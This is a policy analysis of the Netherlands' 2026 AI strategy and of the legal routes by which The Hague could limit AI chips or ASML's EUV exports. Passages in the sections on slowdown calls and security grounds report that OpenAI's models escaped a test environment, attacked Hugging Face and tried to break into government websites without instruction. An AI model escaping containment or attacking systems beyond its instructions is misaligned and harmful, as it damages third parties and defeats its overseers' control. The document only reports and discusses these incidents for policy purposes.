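The cabinet's list of dangers begins with misuse, such as AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation, and also includes systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, and changes in warfare. It mentions "systemic risks" too, but its examples are the erosion of human autonomy and the energy and land that data centres use. The AI Act uses the term differently, so readers who know it only from the act could easily overestimate how much the strategy covers the most capable models.

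The ministers observed that AI was developing faster than governments could agree on its use, and that the many international forums on the subject often overlapped. The Netherlands would therefore concentrate on a few coalitions. It also planned to use its chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 and its EU presidency in 2029. Both would be natural occasions for a Dutch initiative on chips if a future cabinet wanted one.

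The strategy describes ASML as a European strength. The ministers called the Dutch role in the chip industry indispensable and said it brought economic and diplomatic advantages. They also wrote that, to promote access to advanced AI, the Netherlands should consider what it could offer as well as what it needed. This suggests that the government would rather use ASML's position to obtain access to models than give up sales to slow their development, although the strategy does not explicitly propose such a bargain.

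### What action line 2.4 commits the Netherlands to

The sentence on compute governance comes at the end of action line 2.4, on risks from strategic AI capabilities. The action line first lists instruments the government already uses: export controls on dual-use AI applications, measures against the leakage of advanced knowledge, and screening of foreign investment. The ministers then write that the Netherlands is exploring additional forms of international governance for powerful AI infrastructure with like-minded countries, "such as compute governance". These are meant to promote responsible use and oversight, and reduce the risks of misuse and escalation.

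The government promises only "exploring", so Dutch officials would keep this promise if they discussed the subject seriously with a few other governments and then decided against it. The strategy names no partners, sets no deadline and assigns no money or lead ministry to the work.

Restricting the talks to like-minded countries probably leaves out China. Those countries could control what China buys, as the Netherlands and the United States already do, but they could not agree on a worldwide cap because they could not limit what China makes for itself.

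The phrase "responsible use and oversight" best fits measures that apply once chips exist. Governments could keep a register of large data centres, make cloud companies check who rents their computing power, or send inspectors. An output cap would apply earlier, in the chip factory. The words "such as" leave room for a cap, but the sentence can't fairly be read as Dutch support for one. The stated purpose is also narrower than many supporters of a cap would like. Misuse and escalation are dangers from people and states, much as in the 2024 threat analysis, and the sentence does not mention AI that escapes human control.

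In the document, the ministers put compute governance under sovereignty, next to investment screening, rather than under responsible and safe use. They seem to have seen it as an extension of economic security policy. That could make it easier for the ministries that handle export controls to take up the idea, but it also ties the idea to keeping technology away from rivals.

The strategy contains no cap on chips or training compute, no pause in AI development and no new restriction on ASML. It also does not address whether the Netherlands or the EU would have the power to agree to such measures. The Dutch government's English summary leaves out compute governance, so a foreign diplomat who read only the summary would not know that the Dutch were exploring it.

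Action line 3.4 may be more useful to a government that wants Dutch support for limits. In it, the ministers say the Netherlands will work towards international agreements on the safe development of AI, access to it and its use, and on transparency and crisis response. "Work towards" is stronger than "exploring", and "safe development" could include limits on training. But the line is about AI-driven threats such as cyberattacks, disinformation and risky military uses, and does not mention computing power.

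The cabinet promised to report on the strategy every two years. The first report would be due in mid-2028, unless members of parliament ask sooner what the exploration has found.

### A safety institute, still under study

The strategy is a little more concrete about testing. Under action line 3.3, the Netherlands will seek a link with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members compare methods for testing advanced models. It succeeded an earlier network of government AI safety institutes. The Dutch wording could mean full membership or a looser tie. The EU already takes part through the Commission, and the Netherlands has no national institute to represent it.

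The cabinet said in the same line that it was studying whether a Dutch AI safety institute would be desirable and feasible. The idea grew out of a motion calling for an independent AI council, which Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA and Six Dijkstra submitted in September 2025 and the Tweede Kamer adopted. The government first considered giving this role to a planned advisory council on digitalisation, but decided not to set that council up formally. Instead, it had a body called the Digitale Doetank study a safety institute modelled on the British one.

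Aerdts expected the advisory report in September 2026 and wanted to wait for it before deciding on the institute's tasks and powers. But on 16 September Henri Bontenbal, leader of the coalition party CDA, backed a proposal for an institute, possibly together with Germany and France, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*. The next day Prime Minister Jetten said he wanted one too, as Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported. He preferred to work with France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

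When the cabinet adopted a new national vision on AI seven weeks later, on 6 November, it was still investigating the "possible" establishment of an institute, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026). The Delta Instituut, a separate initiative from outside government, was working on a plan for an institute to inform politicians about AI's effects on society. In June the government had set aside no money for it.

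The Commission supervises the companies that build the most capable models, and a Dutch institute would not give The Hague power over them. The D66 members pointed out that the British institute tests models under access agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A Dutch one would need similar agreements, or would need the Commission to appoint its staff as experts. The institute could give the government a technical judgement of its own. Without that, Dutch ministers deciding whether a limit on computing power was justified would depend largely on what companies and foreign governments told them.

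### Calls for a slowdown

Pressure to slow AI development reached Dutch politics in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly and gambling with people's lives. In a separate news report, an Anthropic employee warned that AI might wipe out humanity. On 12 September the newspaper NRC reported that Anthropic's chief executive had urged AI companies to slow down while they still could.

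Parties from different parts of the political spectrum raised the subject. Stoffer, of the small orthodox Protestant SGP, asked the government about the resignation on 10 September (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*). Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, raised AI during the main budget debate on 16 September. Other members mostly joked about Jetten's use of AI to write social media posts. Bontenbal took Dassen more seriously and said the CDA would support a full debate on AI if Dassen requested one.

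The following week, news broke that OpenAI's models had also tried to break into American government websites without being told to. Dassen then called for a "breathing space" for models that their makers could no longer control, according to EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf*. This is close to a call for a pause, but it leaves open whether companies would have to stop training such models, using them or both, and who would enforce it.

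The Dutch security authorities focused on human attackers. Infostart's *Az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat, hírszerzési figyelmeztetés érkezett egy uniós országból* (2026) reported on 24 September that the intelligence services, the police, the public prosecutor and others had warned that AI was making cyberattacks larger and more complex. According to Blik op Nieuws' *AI versnelt en vergroot de dreiging*, they added that attackers did not need the most advanced models. They asked managers to prioritise cybersecurity, which is sound advice but does not address models that start an attack on their own.

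Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, put that problem to five members of the government on 25 September. He asked whether the incidents at OpenAI had led them to revise the 2024 threat analysis, and which Dutch and European authorities could investigate a danger that came from a company's own AI system and, if necessary, end it immediately. The first question seems hard to dismiss, because the services had based their forecast on people deliberately misusing AI, while in these incidents the models had gone beyond their instructions. That is still far from AI taking control over people, but it is no longer a purely theoretical concern.

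The cabinet responded cautiously to Dassen's June policy paper on how politicians should steer AI. In *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), published on 25 September, the cabinet agreed that AI's impact would only grow and said it wanted the Netherlands to use the opportunities while keeping a grip on the effects. Prime Minister Jetten had gone somewhat further the week before, when he said he wanted to discuss guardrails for AI with like-minded countries around the UN General Assembly. But guardrails can mean many things, and supporting them does not necessarily mean supporting a slower pace of AI development.

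These statements roughly show where the parties stand. Volt has asked for the most, and at least two of the three coalition parties support a safety institute. But supporting a research institute or a debate is much easier than voting for a limit that would affect Dutch companies. In November, Dassen submitted a motion on a different instrument, liability for damage caused by AI models (Dassen's *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (2026)). Liability could make developers more careful, but it would not stop them from training larger models.

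The cabinet's vision of 6 November returned to the themes of July. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes it as a 28-page letter. Aerdts asked where the Netherlands wanted to lead and where it should draw boundaries. The boundaries in the cabinet's announcement concerned fundamental rights, public values and the uses of AI that the EU already bans. The cabinet also wanted continued access to the best AI technology and promised to set out in early 2027 how much computing power the country needed.

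This time the government set aside €120 million, from 2027, to take part in a European AI project, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). The project may be the Frontier AI initiative, which the cabinet doubted in November 2025 but had shown conditional interest in by August 2026. The vision also describes ASML as a "unique asset in the global AI stack". A government seeking Dutch support for a limit on chip equipment would have to persuade ministers to restrict a company they consider unique, just as they were starting to fund a European alternative to American AI.

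## Which limits on chips or equipment The Hague could promise alone

The Dutch government has not promised anyone a limit on AI chips, so this section tests its powers against five hypothetical promises that cover most of the range: refusing licences to named end users, a yearly quota on exported machines, a ceiling on the machines ASML may build, a cap on AI clusters or training runs in the Netherlands, and a treaty with inspections and shared export data. The Hague could make the first promise alone with some confidence, and could also make parts of the last two alone. No court has ruled on any of the five, so any prediction of how a case would end is inferred from rulings about other goods.

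### Refusing named end users

The Hague could promise on its own that restricted machines will not go to particular factories, such as those of SMIC or Huawei. It already decides ASML's export licences under the Dual-Use Regulation, and no other member state could overrule a refusal.

The obvious tool is a policy rule, a published statement of how a minister will use a power. Under Dutch administrative law, a minister must follow such a rule unless special circumstances would make the result disproportionate. The rule could name factories and set a presumption of refusal, but officials would still have to examine each application. An unconditional promise to refuse would probably fail in court, because the EU regulation requires the authorities to consider all relevant factors.

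Naming factories also suits Dutch policy better than naming countries. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in May 2026, Sjoerdsma called the cabinet's approach "surgical" and said it aimed at non-proliferation and preventing undesirable end use. The government would probably win a court case over a refusal if it had recent evidence about the factory.

The promise might not last, because a later minister could withdraw the rule at any time or quietly grant a single licence. A foreign partner could ask for advance notice, say 30 days, of any licence for a listed factory. This would prevent a Dutch cabinet from changing its mind in secret, though it could still change its mind.

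### A yearly quota, worked through

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 standard models and four of the newest type, according to its *Financial performance*. If sales were cut by a quarter, to 36, customers would get 12 fewer machines. Compared with ASML's 2026 capacity of about 65 standard machines, a ceiling of 36 would be a cut of nearly half.

ASML's sales figures by country combine all types of machine. Finviz gives China 33% of system sales in 2025, South Korea 25%, Taiwan 22%, the United States 12% and Japan 5%. (Tom's Hardware treats these as shares of the number of machines, but TrendForce traces the Chinese figure to net system sales in ASML's own presentation.) China receives no EUV machines. Dividing the 48 among the other buyers in proportion to their shares gives a rough estimate:

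| Destination | EUV machines in 2025 (estimate) | Proportional share of the cut | Would The Hague have a licence to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 18 | 4 or 5 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| United States | 9 | 2 | Normally not |
| Japan | 4 | 1 | Normally not |
| Elsewhere | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | Not for sales within the EU |

The estimate is probably too low for Taiwan and South Korea, which have most of the leading-edge factories. The shares also change quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea accounted for 45% of revenue, according to heise online.

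EUV machines brought in 48% of ASML's €24.5 billion in system sales, or about €11.8 billion. Losing a quarter of that would cost the company roughly €2.9 billion a year, about 9% of its total revenue.

A quota that looks neutral would in practice favour American and Japanese buyers, as the last column of the table shows. The EU's standing authorisation, EU001, normally covers exports to the United States and Japan, so almost all 12 refusals would fall on South Korea and Taiwan. Those two would lose more than a third of their machines, while American and Japanese buyers would lose none.

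Suppose ASML has shipped 36 machines by October and then applies to send another to SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker. Officials know the buyer, have no concern about the country and expect the factory to make memory for commercial data centres. Their only reason to refuse would be that ASML had already shipped 36 machines. Refusing on that basis would not be a case-by-case assessment, and the end use is not undesirable by the standards Dutch ministers apply.

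A minister could reply that the danger lies in the world's total supply of AI chips, and every additional machine adds to it. That position is coherent, but it applies equally to the first machine of the year, which the minister would have approved. It also conflicts with what the Dutch government told parliament in November 2025, when China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), Vincent Karremans, then economic affairs minister, called export controls a non-proliferation instrument that governments should use as precisely as possible, and considered it undesirable to impose them without clear security grounds. Lawyers in Seoul could cite that letter against the minister's argument.

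The Dual-Use Regulation provides a convenient form for a quota, a global licence with a maximum quantity, but no reason for choosing 36. The Hague could not use its national list instead, because EUV machines are in Annex I of the regulation. It would have more freedom over the older DUV machines on its own list, but would still have to justify a quota on public security grounds. A lawful EUV quota would almost certainly need a decision by the EU. If a Dutch minister imposed one alone anyway, the next minister could end it by issuing a larger licence in January.

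### World trade law

A quota would also conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade in goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports through "quotas, import or export licences or other measures". It allows temporary limits when food or other essential products run critically short at home, but the Netherlands has no shortage of EUV machines. In 2014 the EU, together with the United States and Japan, used Article XI to win a case against China's export quotas on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

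The main defence is Article XXI, which lets a WTO member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". For goods like these, the action must concern trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, or the member must take it during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments long disagreed about whether a WTO panel could review these claims. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could. It would judge for itself whether an emergency existed but leave the member wide discretion over what was necessary. Panels ruling on American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022 required an emergency comparable in gravity to war, a reading the United States rejected.

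Refusing a machine to a Chinese factory with military customers fits the first of these grounds reasonably well, but refusing one to SK Hynix does not. To justify the second refusal, the Netherlands would have to argue that the growth of AI computing power was itself an international emergency. An agreement among many governments would make that argument more plausible, while a Dutch declaration alone would make it only slightly more so.

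South Korea and Taiwan are both WTO members and could complain, most likely against the EU, which is responsible for trade policy. South Korea could also invoke its free trade agreement with the EU, which similarly bans export restrictions. The WTO has lacked a working appeals body since December 2019, so a complainant might win and still see the case stall on appeal. Even if a WTO ruling could not be enforced, the Commission could sue the Netherlands in the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 case about a Hungarian law on foreign universities, that court held that a member state that breaks WTO rules can also breach EU law.

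### A ceiling on what ASML builds

The Hague may have more freedom to limit manufacturing, because the EU's trade powers do not cover production as such. But no Dutch statute clearly allows a minister to cap a company's output, so the government would need both houses of parliament to pass a new act, which would be difficult for a minority cabinet. The government would probably also have to send the draft to the Commission and wait at least three months, as EU law requires for many national product rules.

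The Commission's main concern would be ASML's sales figures rather than the company's opponents in court. Customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for only about 1% of system sales in 2025, so a ceiling on production would in effect be an export quota. There is a loose precedent from 1974, when the Court of Justice ruled against a Dutch scheme that limited the growing of hyacinth bulbs by licence. That case depended on EU farm rules that have no equivalent for machines, but it shows that calling a measure a production rule does not protect it from challenge under EU law.

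ASML could also claim that the ceiling interfered with its property and demand compensation. It could expand abroad, although moving the final assembly of EUV machines would take years. A ceiling would be harder to undo than a licensing policy, because a later cabinet would need a majority in both houses to repeal it.

Dutch policy currently helps ASML expand. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Update halfgeleiderbeleid* (2025), Karremans wrote that he was doing his utmost to secure enough electricity for ASML's planned site in Eindhoven by 1 January 2028. The government and the region had also agreed to speed up 17,000 extra homes, on top of 45,130 already planned, in the area where ASML is growing. If the government did less of this, ASML would probably expand more slowly, and no law would be needed. But a foreign government could hardly verify a promise to help ASML less.

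### A cap on clusters or training runs

The Hague can limit the size of data centres through planning law without another government's consent. It could tighten its existing restriction on very large sites by changing a decree, but a later cabinet could reverse the change. A developer might argue that the rule restricted its freedom to provide services. In 2018 the Court of Justice accepted in principle that the Dutch town of Appingedam could use zoning to keep a shoe shop out of a retail park, provided that the rule was proportionate. A data centre rule based on land and electricity would probably pass a similar test.

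The present rule is a weak limit on AI. It applies only to sites that exceed both 10 hectares and 70 megawatts, so a data centre on a smaller site could use far more power without being covered. Even 70 megawatts could run about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022 that needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips could perform 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, in about two months.

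A direct cap on training runs would probably conflict with the AI Act, at least for models meant for the EU market, so the Dutch government could not safely promise one alone. It could promise a tighter limit on sites, but other countries might not value that promise much, because companies could train their models elsewhere.

### A treaty with inspections and shared data

The Netherlands has accepted international control of a strategic technology before. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, the Dutch, British and West German governments agreed to jointly supervise their shared uranium enrichment programme, including transfers of its technology to other countries. The Netherlands is also a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors are based in The Hague and visit chemical plants in member countries. Neither is a perfect model. Nuclear energy has its own European treaty, and the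 Dutch state part-owns the enrichment company Urenco, while ASML is a listed company.

On this pattern, The Hague could probably agree alone to let foreign inspectors visit ASML's factories and to give them figures on machines sold. Parliament would need to pass a law giving the inspectors access. The Dual-Use Regulation encourages governments to exchange information with countries outside the EU, though the treaty would have to protect ASML's trade secrets. Because ASML's engineers service machines in customers' factories, the company could also help a treaty body keep a register of where the EUV machines are.

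Any treaty clause on which exports to allow would fall under the EU's powers. If the Dutch government signed such a clause without authorisation, the Commission could take the Netherlands to court, as it did with Greece and Sweden over mere proposals. A treaty limited to inspections and data would be safer, but the government would still have to coordinate it with Brussels first.

This would be the hardest of the five promises for a later cabinet to abandon, because the Dutch constitution requires parliament's approval both to enter a treaty and to leave one.

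| Promise | Power and instrument | Who else must agree | Likely challenge (inferred) | How a later cabinet could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse named end users | National licensing under EU rules; a policy rule | Nobody | ASML argues that officials prejudged its application | Withdraw the rule or grant a licence |
| Yearly export quota | No secure national power for EUV; limited power for older DUV | The EU | Breach of free exports and GATT Article XI | Issue a larger licence, or ask the EU to change an EU quota |
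| Ceiling on machines built | A new Dutch act | Both houses of parliament | ASML calls it a disguised export quota and claims compensation | Pass another act |
| Cap on clusters or training runs | Planning decree for sites; no secure power over training | Nobody for sites; the EU for training | Developers cite free movement or the AI Act | Amend the decree |
| Treaty with inspections and data | National power over inspections; EU power over export terms | Treaty partners and the Dutch parliament; the EU for export terms | The Commission sues over clauses on exports | Withdraw with parliament's approval |

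### Acting first on security grounds

A Dutch government that wanted to go further would have a respectable argument. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and judges are reluctant to second-guess ministers about it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked outside computers without instructions, so a minister could now argue that the danger no longer depends on who owns the chips. A refusal would also take effect immediately, while a court case could last for years, as Sweden's did. If ministers thought a catastrophe was close, they might reasonably decide to act before the legal question was settled and defend the decision in court afterwards.

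The argument is strongest for a short emergency stop. It is weaker for a lasting limit, because the government would have to show that the limit would reduce the danger and that its own policy is consistent with that aim. Existing EUV machines would keep printing chips, and the government would still approve 36 new machines a year. ASML's lawyers could also cite the 2024 threat analysis, in which the Dutch intelligence services saw little danger from autonomous AI. If the services changed that judgement, the government's case would be much stronger.

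A Dutch limit might not last even until a final judgment, because the Court of Justice can order interim measures within months, as it did in 2021 when it told Poland to stop mining coal at Turów. Even if the courts were slow, a foreign government would be unwise to rely on a limit protected mainly by that delay.

### What the Nexperia order proves

In September 2025 the Dutch government showed how quickly it can act alone. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. The minister, Karremans, had received evidence that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company he controlled. On 30 September Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had invoked before. For up to a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual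 property, operations or staff without permission, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

Karremans informed Germany and the United Kingdom very early because Nexperia had important factories there. He told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025) that he informed the Commission only after issuing the order. The order also reached factories outside the Netherlands because it worked through the Dutch head office, which controls the foreign subsidiaries.

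As written, the act could also apply to ASML. The original text, in the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets a minister forbid the holder of goods to change their condition, use or location. A minister could read that as a power to keep finished EUV machines in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. Intentionally breaking an order was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A company can ask a court to review an order, but Baker McKenzie notes that the request does not suspend the order.

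The act is hard to use for a limit on AI chips because it exists to keep goods available in an emergency, and a limit would make them scarcer. Dutch law forbids ministers to use a power for any purpose other than the one for which parliament granted it. Karremans also stressed that he had designed the Nexperia order to allow, and indeed require, production and exports to continue. The government might just be able to defend holding back a few EUV machines as a reserve for European factories, but it could not plausibly defend a permanent worldwide cap that way. An order that stopped exports would also have to comply with EU export rules.

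An order might also be expensive for the state, because the 1952 text entitles owners to compensation for losses the order causes. At ASML's average gross margin of 52.8%, blocking 12 EUV machines would cost the company around €1.5 billion a year in gross profit. It is uncertain how much of that the state would owe.

The order's history would not reassure a foreign partner. China retaliated against it by restricting Nexperia's exports. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, because China had begun to approve the exports again and he wanted to help the talks. Nexperia still had to report transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. In December he said the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve. The order was due to expire at the end of September 2026, and it is unclear whether the government renewed it.

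Wingtech challenged the order, according to *Wingtech Appeals Dutch Decision to Take Control of Nexperia*, but no ruling on its legality seems to have followed. The well-known judgments come from a separate company-law case that Nexperia's own directors brought before the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam. In October 2025 the chamber suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares under a court-appointed administrator. On 11 February 2026 it ordered a formal investigation of the company, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In November it imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech said it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). These rulings concern mismanagement and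 don't establish that a minister may use the Goods Availability Act to control exports, let alone limit the world's supply of chips.

### A quiet understanding with ASML

The government could avoid most of this by asking ASML to postpone its expansion or put suspicious customers at the back of the queue, neither of which requires a licence decision. ASML depends on the government for power, roads and housing, and the two already meet regularly in a semiconductor board. Such an understanding could also start within weeks.

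But ASML has strong reasons to refuse a general slowdown. It has planned large increases in EUV capacity for 2027, and in 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral. Its directors would need to explain to shareholders why the company was turning away orders. Slowing down could also breach EU competition law, which prohibits a dominant company, as ASML clearly is in EUV machines, from abusing its position by limiting production "to the prejudice of consumers". A minister's encouragement would probably not protect ASML, because companies can generally cite state pressure as a defence only when the law leaves them no choice.

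Trade law could still apply if the deal were informal. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled on a complaint by the European Community, the EU's predecessor, about Japan's government pressing chipmakers, without a binding order, not to export certain chips below cost. The panel found that this pressure could count as an export restriction under Article XI. Official encouragement can also breach EU law. In 1982 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland over a "Buy Irish" campaign that nobody had to follow.

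Nexperia's case also suggests that a company's agreements with the government may not last. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025), Nexperia began talks with the ministry on its own initiative in late 2023, and the two reached agreements about how the company would operate. The Enterprise Chamber later found indications that Nexperia's director had changed strategy under the threat of sanctions and that the agreements "were no longer adhered to". ASML's ownership is very different, but a new chief executive or a larger rival could also lead it to change strategy.

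An understanding could work for smaller measures, such as early warning of unusual orders, stricter checks on who buys used machines, or the register of EUV machines. Most would cost ASML little and would help The Hague keep its promise about named end users.

### How a treaty could feed Annex I

The EU's powers stand in the way of most of these promises, but the same rules could also make a promise stronger. Under Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation, the Commission can also update Annex I to follow treaties that member states have ratified. This route is not new. Annex I already implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, alongside the lists from Wassenaar and the other regimes. By inference, a treaty on AI chips could use it as follows:

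1. The Council authorises the member states to join the treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty.
2. The member states ratify it.
3. The Commission adds the machines and chips on the treaty's list to Annex I.
4. Exporters in all 27 countries need a licence for them, and The Hague continues to decide on ASML's applications.

This would have a firmer legal basis than the route the EU took in 2025, because the Commission would no longer need to describe a commitment among EU governments as one they had accepted within Wassenaar. Russia could not block the list unless the negotiators gave it a veto in the new treaty.

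It is less clear how many member states would have to ratify. A large majority might be enough, because Article 17 refers to "Member States" without adding "all", and the 2025 update went ahead even though Cyprus is not in Wassenaar. The Netherlands alone almost certainly would not be enough, since one country could then write export rules for the other 26. The Hague can therefore use this route only after persuading its partners.

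Article 17 is not enough to cap sales, because Annex I determines which items need a licence, not how many a company may sell. A treaty that set quantities would need a second EU measure, either a new regulation or a restriction under the general export regulation's clause on international undertakings. The EU would also have to remove the machines from EU001 so that American and Japanese buyers came under the same quota as South Korean and Taiwanese ones.

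With both measures in place, the minister facing the SK Hynix application would have a proper reason to refuse it, because the quota would be an international obligation that licensing authorities have to consider. If South Korea had joined the treaty, it would have little ground to complain to the WTO. A foreign government would want a Dutch promise to be hard to reverse, and a later Dutch cabinet that regretted the arrangement could not take ASML's machines off the EU's list by itself.
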